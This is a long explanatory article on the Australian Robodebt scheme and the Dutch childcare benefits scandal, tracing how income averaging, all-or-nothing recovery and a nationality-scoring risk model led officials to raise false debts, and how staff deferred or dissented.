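# Frontline staff deference and dissent in the Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits scandals

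## The two schemes and the inquiries into them

Robodebt was an Australian government programme that, between 2015 and 2019, raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. It relied on tax records that could not by themselves show whether anyone owed money. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*, began earlier and ended at about the same time. The Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefit and reclaimed what it had already paid, often a full year at a time and often on a weak suspicion of fraud. Both schemes needed frontline staff to open files, send letters and take calls. Many of these officials deferred, applying what a system, a rule or a superior had determined without testing whether it was right in the case at hand. Others dissented by telling a superior, a colleague or an outside body that the practice was wrong, or by declining to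 carry it out.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, ran Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits. A separate Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. Robodebt started as an idea among DHS employees. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed to its development, and in May the government put it into the federal Budget as the largest part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. DSS lawyers had warned in late 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the legislation. The official inquiry, whose overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), concluded that the proposal that went to Cabinet dealt with this problem by leaving the method out and falsely stating that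 the way the department assessed income would not change.

DHS compared what recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. The comparison found 866,857 mismatches in the first three financial years it covered. If a recipient could not explain a mismatch, or never saw the letter about it, DHS spread their income evenly over fortnights (income averaging) and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged figure was too high. It recovered debts by deducting money from current benefits, sending debt collectors or seizing tax refunds. DHS ran pilots in 2015, released an online platform to a limited group in July 2016 and opened it fully that September.

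Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government carried on until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. *Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a royal commission, estimates that A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts was raised against about 433,000 people, and that the Commonwealth pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

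Redress has come through two settlements. In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline from The Conversation. The settlement did not compensate people for the harm the debts had caused. The Royal Commission later obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used that evidence to argue in court that the first settlement had been unfair. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025.

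The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out the terms of the settlement. The total of A$548.5 million consists of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Claimants can take a fixed payment, proposed at A$350 to A$1,750 depending on the type of debt, or ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for personal injury. People close to someone who died may also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and the bereavement materially contributed to a psychiatric illness of their own. The Commonwealth admitted no liability, but on the day of the agreement the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

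A Federal Court judge approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, and the total cost of Robodebt to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The A$1.73 billion in debts, the interest and the second settlement add up to nearly that amount, so most of the cost is probably money the Commonwealth had no right to. Claimants will not receive the whole A$475 million, because the commission of the litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, comes out of it. The funder asked for about A$71 million, the court halved that, and the funder is now challenging the cut, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. If the cut stands, roughly A$439 million remains, an average of about A$3,500 per registered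 claimant. The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are due to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands the tax authority pays childcare benefit through a division called Toeslagen ("benefits"). Parents receive an advance based on their own estimate of income and childcare hours, and settle up after the year ends. They must also pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Estimates are often wrong, so some reclaiming is routine, but two practices made it ruinous. The first was all-or-nothing recovery. If a parent could not prove, or had not paid, part of their own share, Toeslagen reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. The second came from a team called CAF, set up in 2013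 after an outcry over organised benefit fraud. CAF investigated "facilitators" such as childminding agencies and treated their clients as a group. Its best-known case, CAF-11, affected about 300 parents who had used a single agency.

The Dutch scandal has no single start or end date. The harm built up from the mid-2000s and became worse after 2013. The National Ombudsman, a lawyer for the CAF-11 parents, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually exposed it between 2017 and 2019. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned its earlier view that the law required full recovery. The government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. Its formal response that day called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government, a phrase two ministers repeated three years later in a letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Parlementaire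 enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024).

The number of known victims has grown with the effort to find them. In 2020 the usual estimate was about 26,000 parents. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000, not counting their children and former partners, who have separate schemes. Since December 2020 recognised parents have been entitled to a lump sum of at least €30,000, with more for those who can show larger losses, and the state has cancelled or taken over many of their debts. The government set aside half a billion euros for this in early 2020, and the cost has since risen to several billion. The Dutch sum looks very generous compared with the Australian fixed payments, though the typical Dutch claim had also been much larger, and many families had waited a decade.

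### How much the machines decided

Robodebt's automation was rather primitive. It matched two sets of records and then did a division, without learning from data or predicting anyone's behaviour. Before 2015, a mismatch only prompted a review. DHS compliance officers carried out about 20,000 of these a year, looking at the file, speaking to the recipient and, if necessary, requiring pay details from the employer. Robodebt was new because a mismatch could become a debt without any of these steps, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

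Robodebt's online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). These new staff had to explain and defend debts they had not calculated, in a scheme that was meant to run almost without officials.

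An algorithm played only a part in the Dutch scandal, although the case is known, especially abroad, as the one in which an algorithm branded parents as fraudsters. Toeslagen used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and one of its indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. A high score sent an application to an employee for manual review, but it did not stop a benefit or set the size of a claim. People ran the CAF investigations, chose which agencies to pursue and decided to halt payments to every client. All-or-nothing recovery, which accounts for much of the financial ruin, came from a reading of the law that officials applied and judges upheld for years. Toeslagen could have done most of the same damage without the model. This matters for explaining why staff went along, because officials were handling cases that the model had not decided for them.

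### Officials and their discretion

Scholars tend to discuss both scandals as cases in which officials lost the freedom to judge, using vocabulary from two works. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because rules never settle every case and someone has to decide the rest. He called this freedom discretion, and officials can use it with kindness or with prejudice. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how large Dutch agencies, such as the one for student grants, were removing that discretion by computerising their work. Officials first worked at screens that told them what to enter, and later took no part in individual decisions. The real discretion passed to the people who designed the system and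 turned the law into code. Robodebt fits this account very closely, but the Dutch scandal fits it only partly, because its officials still handled files by hand and were bound largely by a strict rule and their superiors' instructions.

### The three inquiries

Nearly everything known about the staff comes from three official inquiries, which differed in scope and in powers.

Australia appointed a royal commission, its strongest form of public inquiry, on 18 August 2022. Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland, led it alone. She was to find out who had set up Robodebt and why, how the government had handled warnings, complaints and legal challenges, how it had used debt collectors, and what human and economic harm the scheme had caused. A royal commission can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices for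 information and 180 for documents, and held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, by its own count. It received more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth and 1,099 submissions. The witnesses included Morrison, the former heads of both departments and the middle managers who had drafted the proposal.

Direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that Holmes built much of her account from emails and briefings, and she did not always believe the witnesses. Two of the DHS officials behind the original idea, for example, told her they had not known of the DSS advice against it until they gave evidence. She concluded that one had been aware of the DSS objections and that the other had received and read them, but she could not conclude that either had meant to mislead Cabinet. Her report, published in July 2023, is most reliable where it weighs an official's word against the record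 in this way. A sealed chapter recommended referring certain individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, though a referral is a request to investigate and does not prove wrongdoing.

Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her preface described dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of a legal basis, and the failure of the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other watchdogs to hinder it. Chapter 13 of the report is about DHS employees' experience of administering the scheme, and a separate group of recommendations covers how the agency should listen to its frontline staff (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

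The first Dutch inquiry was much quicker. In 2020 the lower house set up a parliamentary questioning committee (POK, after its Dutch name), a short form of inquiry that can summon witnesses and hear them under oath. It mainly examined what ministers had known about the treatment of parents and what they had done about it. In November it questioned current and former ministers, including Prime Minister Mark Rutte, along with officials from the tax authority and the ministries. Its report of 17 December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the administration of childcare benefit had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

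The Dutch parliament then held a full parliamentary inquiry, its most powerful instrument. The inquiry committee (PEFD) looked well beyond childcare benefit, at how the state had fought fraud across social security and benefits from 1992 to 2021 and how this had affected people. It held public hearings in the autumn of 2023 with affected citizens, judges, officials and politicians, and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Law"), on 26 February 2024. The committee concluded that all three branches of the state, including the courts and parliament itself, had been blind to people and the law, and that citizens' lives had been crushed as a result. It added that the underlying patterns still existed and that another scandal could happen without the right measures and safeguards.

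## How Robodebt removed checking by compliance officers

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer had to find out whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt that work fell to the person who supposedly owed the money, and if they did not do it, DHS raised the debt anyway. DHS made this change in 2015, a year before the online platform, when staff still processed each case by hand. Putting an official back into the process in 2017 did not reverse the change. Following one invented case through each version of the scheme shows what changed and when.

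### A false debt, worked through

Take a single woman without children who earned A$2,600 a fortnight for the first ten fortnights of the 2012–13 financial year. She lost her job in mid-November and spent the other sixteen fortnights on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit. In each fortnight on the allowance, she correctly reported nil income to Centrelink. After the year ended, her employer told the tax office that it had paid her A$26,000.

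Under benefit law, the payment for each fortnight depended on income in that fortnight. Newstart paid someone in her position roughly A$490 a fortnight that year, before any supplements. The first A$62 of income in a fortnight did not reduce the payment. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 by 60 cents. She had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed, so she was entitled to the full rate and owed nothing.

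Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26 and puts A$1,000 into every fortnight, including the sixteen in which she earned nothing. The income test then reduces each payment by:

0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544

That is more than the whole payment. On these figures, she was not entitled to any Newstart, and her sixteen truthful reports look false. Her debt is 16 × A$490, or A$7,840. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty, which DHS called a "recovery fee", raises it to A$8,624.

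The result depends on the employment dates her employer reported. DHS usually spread the income over whatever period the employer had given, and employers could give the whole financial year, according to the Commission's overview as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If her employer had entered the real dates, the same calculation would have put A$2,600 into each of the ten fortnights before her claim and found no debt. Two people with the same work history could therefore get opposite results if their employers reported the dates differently.

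Averaging also cannot distinguish her from someone who earned a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year and hid it while on benefit. That person would have the same annual tax record but would actually owe the money. Only pay records or other evidence about particular fortnights can separate the two cases, and DHS had stopped collecting that evidence itself.

Her working year is not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings through the year, which people outside standard full-time work are unlikely to have. Averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He found the method completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

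### Before July 2015

Under the old system, DHS reviewed only the files where an overpayment looked most likely. With A$26,000 in the tax data and no declared income, this case would probably have been near the top of the list. The officer who opened it could see what the woman had told Centrelink and when she had started claiming, and could then contact her and, if necessary, her employer. *Data matching*, a chapter of a 2017 Australian Senate committee report, described officers going straight to employers for date-specific income. Her employer's records would have shown that her last payday was in November, so the officer would have had no debt to raise.

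DHS bore the burden of proof. A mismatch in income records was a reason to investigate, but DHS needed evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight before it could ask for money back.

According to the Attorney-General's Department summary of the Royal Commission's report, officers averaged income relatively rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable. For example, an officer could reasonably average the income of someone who confirmed that they had earned the same wage all year. The Social Security Act 1991 also allowed a form of averaging in a few defined circumstances.

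This history made the later practice easier to defend. In June 2014 the DHS branch that devised Robodebt claimed in an internal minute that legislation was "not a barrier", citing one of those narrow provisions. The Commission found that the branch had completely misunderstood the provision. Two of the officials behind the idea, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, told Holmes they had believed averaging was lawful because DHS had "always" used it to calculate debts. Neither was a lawyer, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew then that the planned use was unlawful. Averaging was an old practice, as they said, but they proposed to drop the other evidence that had made it acceptable.

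DHS had good reason to know how badly averaging would work without that evidence. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts that staff calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent differed. The comparison counted any difference, even a few dollars, so the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of these people owed nothing. Still, replacing an officer's manual calculation with an average would almost always produce the wrong amount, and DHS had this result before the proposal went to ministers.

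### The manual programme of July 2015

DHS tested the new process in the second quarter of 2015. It contacted 1,000 recipients in one phase of the pilot and 1,600 in another, following the manual procedure it planned to use until the online platform was ready. About 60 per cent did not respond, many more than the budget had assumed.

Under the old system, an officer had more work to do if a recipient did not reply, but now the lack of a reply triggered averaging. In a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission described the pilot as "alarming" because the same response rate at full scale would mean that 60 per cent of planned reviews, or about 520,000 of the 866,857 in the original plan, ended in debts that were probably inaccurate. Holmes inferred the inaccuracy from the method, and the 2014 comparison makes that a safe inference.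 The programme started on 1 July regardless, and no written brief on the pilot went to the department's head.

This version looked much like the old one from the outside because officers still did the work, but they now treated the tax office figure as the primary evidence of income and could act on it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. In the invented case, an officer sends the woman a letter giving the A$26,000 figure and asking her to explain the difference. She has moved since 2013 and never sees it. The officer has her sixteen nil reports on file, but the process doesn't require anyone to check whether they were true. When she doesn't reply, the officer applies the average and raises the debt.

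Justice Emilios Kyrou, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, stated that under Robodebt compliance officers no longer used their powers to seek information from employers to establish whether a debt existed. The Senate committee dated the change later, reporting that DHS altered its data-matching protocol in November 2016 to remove the requirement for an officer to verify income manually. By then, staff had been raising debts on averaged income for more than a year. The two accounts are compatible if DHS updated the protocol after the practice had changed, which is likely. The Royal Commission found that an older protocol, dating from 2004, did not accurately describe how DHS was using the tax data.

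On 24 April 2015, before this began, DHS sought policy advice from Emma Kate McGuirk, who directed the section responsible for the income support means test. She supported averaging as long as recipients first had the opportunity to declare their income for each fortnight and averaging remained a "last resort". The Commission noted that DHS's request clearly proposed using averaging before it was a last resort. "Last resort" later became the department's standard defence, but the phrase obscured how much earlier averaging could now be used. Officers in the old system averaged income only after failing to get an answer from the file, the recipient or the employer, whereas the new system could average it after a single unanswered letter.

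The manual programme brought what the Commission called a dramatic increase in the scale of averaging. The first sign of trouble from inside the workforce came when Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. A person handled each case at every stage, under a rule to accept evidence that did not prove the debt, so software cannot have caused this first failure.

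People outside the department had little chance of noticing that that rule had changed. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had engaged in corrupt conduct in 2015 by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission on the proposal.

### The online system of July 2016

The next version, which DHS called the Online Compliance Intervention, took most officers out of the process. In September 2016 it expanded from a final trial group of around 1,000 people to 20,000 notifications a week. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

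A recipient now got a letter and had to explain the mismatch on a website. For the woman in the example there were three main ways this could go:

- She does not see the letter or does not answer it. The system averages her income and raises the debt.
- She logs on, recognises her employer and the A$26,000, and confirms that both are correct. The system averages her income and raises the debt.
- She disputes the figure and provides her actual income for each fortnight. If DHS accepts her evidence, there is no debt.

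The second route was the most unfair, because people who truthfully confirmed a correct income figure could still have their pay averaged. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* records that the website did not warn them that DHS would use their confirmation this way. The third route required documents from four years earlier, but DHS's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed or would not help. Some people who had left a job on bad terms did not want to ask, and others did not want an old employer to know that they had been on welfare.

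DHS had moved the burden of proof without much legal care. It wrote to people, "You need to tell us", but did not issue the letters as formal notices under any of the powers that would have allowed it to demand the information. To charge the penalty, DHS also needed evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, but internal legal advice assumed the breach from the averaged debt. In the invented case, DHS would therefore use the average to show both that the woman had been overpaid and that she was at fault.

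Compliance officers could do very little for recipients who wanted to talk to someone. The staff who designed the system deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push recipients online, and DHS told compliance officers to send people to the website too. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* includes a sample of DHS's standard decision letter for "debt (no customer contact)".

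Compliance officers struggled with the platform too. It sometimes deleted income that recipients had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. A person looking at the file might catch such errors, but a Centrelink worker who spoke to a journalist in January 2017 claimed that officers were not allowed to. According to a summary of the allegations that Self Employed Australia reproduces, staff could not check the automated results against evidence the recipient had already provided, and other directions inhibited them from correcting errors. If so, an officer could have had to leave the debt alone even with an old letter on file showing that the woman's job ended in November.

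This account of the instructions comes from a whistle-blower. In a media statement, the department dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the Commission later called that response specious and found that some staff concerns were valid. The Commission's criticism supports the whistle-blower's general account but does not establish whether every office applied this instruction.

By 27 January 2017 DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The department preferred to cite the share of initial letters sent between July and December 2016 that ended in a debt, which was about 80 per cent. Critics took the other 20 per cent to be an error rate. DHS rejected that reading because the first letter only asked for an explanation. Neither side's argument addressed false debts among the 80 per cent. The woman in the example would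 be counted there as a successful review, even though her debt was false.

In the same week, the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Commission found this was false, and officers who had worked under the old system could have recognised that themselves.

### The manual step of February 2017

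By then the press was putting heavy pressure on the government, and Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, wanted changes. In February 2017 DHS renamed the programme Employment Income Confirmation. It suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Tudge also had DHS remove some of the automation, so that a manual step came before any debt calculated by averaging.

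That put an official at the most important point in the process, when the recipient had not supplied acceptable figures and the system was about to substitute invented ones. An attentive officer could plausibly notice wages counted twice, or a payment that should not have counted as income. The central error was harder to fix. To find out when the woman in the example had been paid, the officer would still need evidence from her or her employer, and the redesign made her responsible for producing it. Without that evidence, the officer could not tell from the A$26,000 figure that her work had stopped in November.

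For that error, the step was close to a nominal human check, in which a person formally reviews a decision but lacks the information, time or authority to change it. An official who finds the arithmetic correct and accepts the averaged income has not checked whether the debt exists. The step may well have prevented other mistakes.

The Commission accepted that Tudge wanted, in part, to make the system work better, but found that he also wanted to repair the public's view of the scheme and avoid open scrutiny of its fundamental features. His messages to the Prime Minister, Malcolm Turnbull, showed that much of his interest in the refinements lay in saving face. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to him about two problems with the basic design, averaging and the reversed burden of proof. He responded to its practical complaints but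 did nothing about either of those problems. Holmes accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but thought he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a senior minister.

After publicly rejecting its own workers' complaints about accuracy, DHS found it necessary to introduce a manual check. The Commission called the check "tacit confirmation" that some of the complaints were right.

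Outside reviewers did not find the underlying problem. The government's Digital Transformation Agency, which worked on the user experience, asked DHS not to present its involvement as an endorsement of the changes, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Data61, part of the national science agency, studied the accuracy of the tax data, but its report was of limited use because someone had accidentally given Data61 faulty data. Even a perfect study would have missed the main problem, because a debt can be false when the tax data are completely accurate, as in the invented case.

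The Ombudsman's investigation did the most to keep the scheme going. In his April 2017 report, he criticised the system's transparency, usability and fairness, but found that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". This test was generous because DHS had stopped looking for the information that would have shown its debts to be wrong, so it often had only the annual figure. DHS employees had also given the Ombudsman a good deal of input, and the Royal Commission later found that both departments had misled his office. Ministers cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

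### The return of averaging in August 2017

In June 2017 the Senate committee recommended suspending the online programme until DHS had made it procedurally fair, and having a team immediately reassess every debt based on averaging (Parliament of Australia, *Conclusions and recommendations*). DHS instead resumed averaging in August for the reviews it had put on hold. The Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, later found that Campbell had caused averaging to resume, The New Daily (2024) reported.

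This version involved more staff than the first online one, since labour-hire workers who joined from 2018 gave recipients someone to phone. In October 2018, reviews moved to a new platform, Check and Update Past Income. The woman in the example now had a better chance of reaching an official who could explain what DHS wanted. She still had to supply her fortnightly income figures, and if she didn't, DHS could still average her income.

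The additional staff seem to have made only a modest difference. According to the Attorney-General's Department, DHS used averaging in 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations across the three financial years from 2017–18. That is lower than the 76 per cent of early 2017, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier figure is a share of people and the later ones are shares of debts. More encouragingly, about 48 per cent of people who received a first letter under the 2017 redesign ended up with no debt. Better communication probably helped many of them, but it could not protect people who never received the letters.

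DHS defended this approach by arguing that recipients had a duty to report their income and knew more about their own jobs than any official did. It said it gave them an opportunity to correct the record and could rely on the best evidence it had if they did not. Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer, made roughly this case in 2018, when the new head of DHS, Renée Leon, asked her whether the programme was lawful.

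Holmes answered that the best available evidence may still be too weak to support a decision. An annual total without information about how it was distributed does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight, and a recipient's silence does not supply that information. Silence was also poor evidence of guilt, because DHS was writing to former recipients at old addresses and through online accounts they had stopped checking.

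### The end in November 2019

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. DHS recalculated it five days later. The following month government lawyers told DHS that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income had varied, as hers had. DHS could have defended averaging in court, but it instead used other evidence to reduce her debt to nil, hoping to end the case. She had to sue the government to get the kind of check that compliance officers used to carry out.

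A second applicant, Deanna Amato, went to court in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser outside politics, said averaged tax data could support a debt only with further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the periods the employer had declared. The woman in the example could never meet that condition, because her income was A$2,600 for ten fortnights and then nothing.

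According to his diary note, the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, instructed the department on 8 November to stop using the tax data as the sole or partial basis for raising debts. On 19 November he announced that debts would no longer be based solely on that data. The Amato case ended with a court declaration that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The department again bore the burden of proof. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

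### Internal review and the tribunal

Anyone who disputed a debt in those years could ask DHS to review it. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* explains that authorised review officers do this work. Their reviews should have been a second chance to catch what the first process missed. A reviewer who asked for evidence of the woman's fortnightly earnings would have found none in the department's case against her.

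Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews in 2017 and gave evidence to the Royal Commission in January 2023. The New Daily's *Senior official admits ‘flawed assumptions’ underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported her account of the assumption inside DHS that staff could rely on tax office data if they could not contact employers. She agreed that averaging could produce inaccurate debts. According to the Goulburn Post, Angus Scott, a barrister assisting the Commission, put it to her that a lawful decision needed evidence and that there was none here. Bundy conceded, with hindsight, that the assumption had been flawed.

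Her evidence describes a working view rather than a written instruction, but a reviewer who shared that view would have had no reason to overturn an averaged debt unless the recipient brought something new. The Commission also received evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People whose debt decisions went against them because they lacked documents therefore needed the same documents to challenge those decisions.

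The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with two tiers for welfare cases, was above the internal reviewers and could set aside a department's decision. In 2016 and 2017, several of its members set aside averaged debts. One particularly clear decision, on 8 March 2017, held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence for the calculation. DHS did not appeal, and Bundy accepted at the Commission that this amounted to admitting the decision was correct.

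However, she had not read it. She said this was because the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and a branch of 400 people could not read them all (The New Daily, 2023). She had not read the 2014 legal advice against averaging either, although she agreed that it was central to her job. She told the Commission that it had been an extremely busy time and that she had assumed others had resolved the question.

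DHS included the decision of 8 March in a document summarising tribunal cases about the online system. Bundy sent the document to Musolino in April 2017 and an updated version in May. The volume of decisions, 13,000, is therefore not a reasonable excuse for missing this one, as it would be for an obscure ruling. The Commission inferred that the decision's importance was obvious to Bundy, and found that she should have read the decision and sought legal advice if she needed it. It put her failure down to a departmental culture that did not allow officials to reflect critically on challenges of this kind. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues that tribunal decisions raised.

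A tribunal decision settled only one case, so it could not directly force reviewers to treat later debts differently. But the law required the head of DSS to apply government policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Under an agreement between the two departments, DHS was supposed to refer a ruling to DSS if it involved a significant error of law or an important policy issue. DSS could then accept the reasoning or appeal to the tribunal's second tier for a clearer answer.

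DHS instead corrected the individual case, obtaining whatever other evidence the tribunal had asked for, and otherwise ignored the decision. The person who appealed might have their debt removed, but everyone else's debts of the same kind remained in place. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which helped DHS because a recipient preparing an appeal could not look up the ruling of 8 March and cite it.

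DSS took little notice until mid-2018, when DHS referred a tribunal decision that relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. Carney had himself ruled against averaging, and he published his legal criticisms of it in April 2018. The Canberra Times reported that the article and the decision led DSS to seek advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August, the firm sent draft advice that DHS could not use averaged tax data to determine what someone was entitled to. DSS paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised, and DHS kept raising debts based on averaging for more than a year.

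## How Dutch officials stopped and reclaimed childcare benefits

Toeslagen kept staff more involved in decisions than Robodebt did. An official usually opened the file, read the parent's papers and decided whether the benefit would continue, so Dutch staff had more chances to catch mistakes than Robodebt's compliance officers had. They caught few mistakes because their instructions were to check whether the papers were complete, and a parent could lose a whole year's benefit over one gap.

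Toeslagen could not check every application. It paid nearly 8 million benefits of all kinds a month, and in 2011 it had about 600 permanent employees and 500 to 600 temporary ones. At first it paid advances and checked afterwards. From 2008 it also examined a limited number of applications while still paying the advances, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). Parents could end up in this group because their benefit was large, a computer model had scored their application as risky, or Toeslagen suspected their childminding agency.

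### How the risk model chose files

The oldest of these methods was a threshold that put anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year into a category called *hot/hor*, short for "high benefit, high risk". The tax authority had borrowed the idea from its VAT work. The state paid the largest share of childcare costs for parents with the lowest incomes, so the threshold mostly caught poor families. In a 2010 memo, an official proposed refining it with a points system. The attached example added 10 points for a foreign nationality, or 30 if it was Nigerian or Dominican, and subtracted 50 if the applicant had assets.

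That was only a proposal, but the self-learning model that Toeslagen adopted three years later also scored nationality. The consultancy Deloitte designed the approach, and Toeslagen rushed the model into use over the last weekend of April 2013, amid a political outcry over benefit fraud. Employees from supervision, customer service and policy chose the indicators from experience. Nobody tested beforehand whether they predicted anything, so the model started with the staff's assumptions about who got applications wrong.

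*Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the clearest account of the scoring. Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month the model added up the points for every application and converted the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff then manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. Toeslagen also described the selection rule slightly differently, as all applications scoring above 0.8 plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

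At 100 files a month, the model would have sent staff about 1,200 a year, from some 583,000 households on childcare benefit. Even over six years, that is far fewer than the 40,000 or more parents whom the state has since recognised as victims. But Toeslagen also used the scores outside the monthly check. It added them to the assessments of a screening team that helped start fraud investigations, and told other agencies that certain addresses had scored highly.

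The nationality indicator separated applicants only into Dutch and non-Dutch, and a Dutch citizen with a second passport counted as Dutch. The scorecard for May 2018 added 8 points for one answer and subtracted 1 for the other. The 8 points evidently went to non-Dutch applicants, since Toeslagen's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk. Applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also got 8 points. Nationality alone could not produce a high score. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long someone has been in the country. Naturalised citizens could therefore still get points for having immigrated.

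Childcare benefit does not depend on Dutch nationality. Foreign parents need lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for residence status. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that scoring nationality was discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. It could prove that the nationality indicator was used from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said its use began in 2013. Toeslagen removed the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors.

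The tax authority told the regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, and Toeslagen's director corrected that statement in April 2019. The 2024 inquiry committee told parliament that it did not investigate officials' intentions, including whether anyone meant to discriminate (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024).

Officials who received a high-scoring file could not see which indicators had raised the score. An official who knew that the points came from a low income, the lack of a partner and a foreign passport might have discounted them. Without that information, the selection could easily look like evidence against the parent. The model was originally meant to find applications likely to contain mistakes, but Toeslagen staff also used it to look for fraud, which blurred what a score meant. Deloitte noted in 2016 that Toeslagen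 staff did not understand the risk scores and that nobody was retraining the model regularly.

The risk model disproportionately selected vulnerable parents. In figures that Toeslagen compiled in 2019, 82.3 per cent of the highest-risk group had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7.3 per cent of other applicants. Single people made up 86.9 per cent of the group and 14 per cent of other applicants. About 21 per cent of the group did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 per cent of other applicants. These differences partly reflect who received the largest benefits, as the government argued, though it accepted that bias might also have contributed. The inquiry committee could not settle the matter because the finance ministry did not supply the model's inputs or results.

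### What officials did with the papers

Selection could delay the payment, and Toeslagen usually asked the parent for evidence. If an official was satisfied, Toeslagen released the payment with any arrears. At least on paper, the outcome therefore depended on this manual check.

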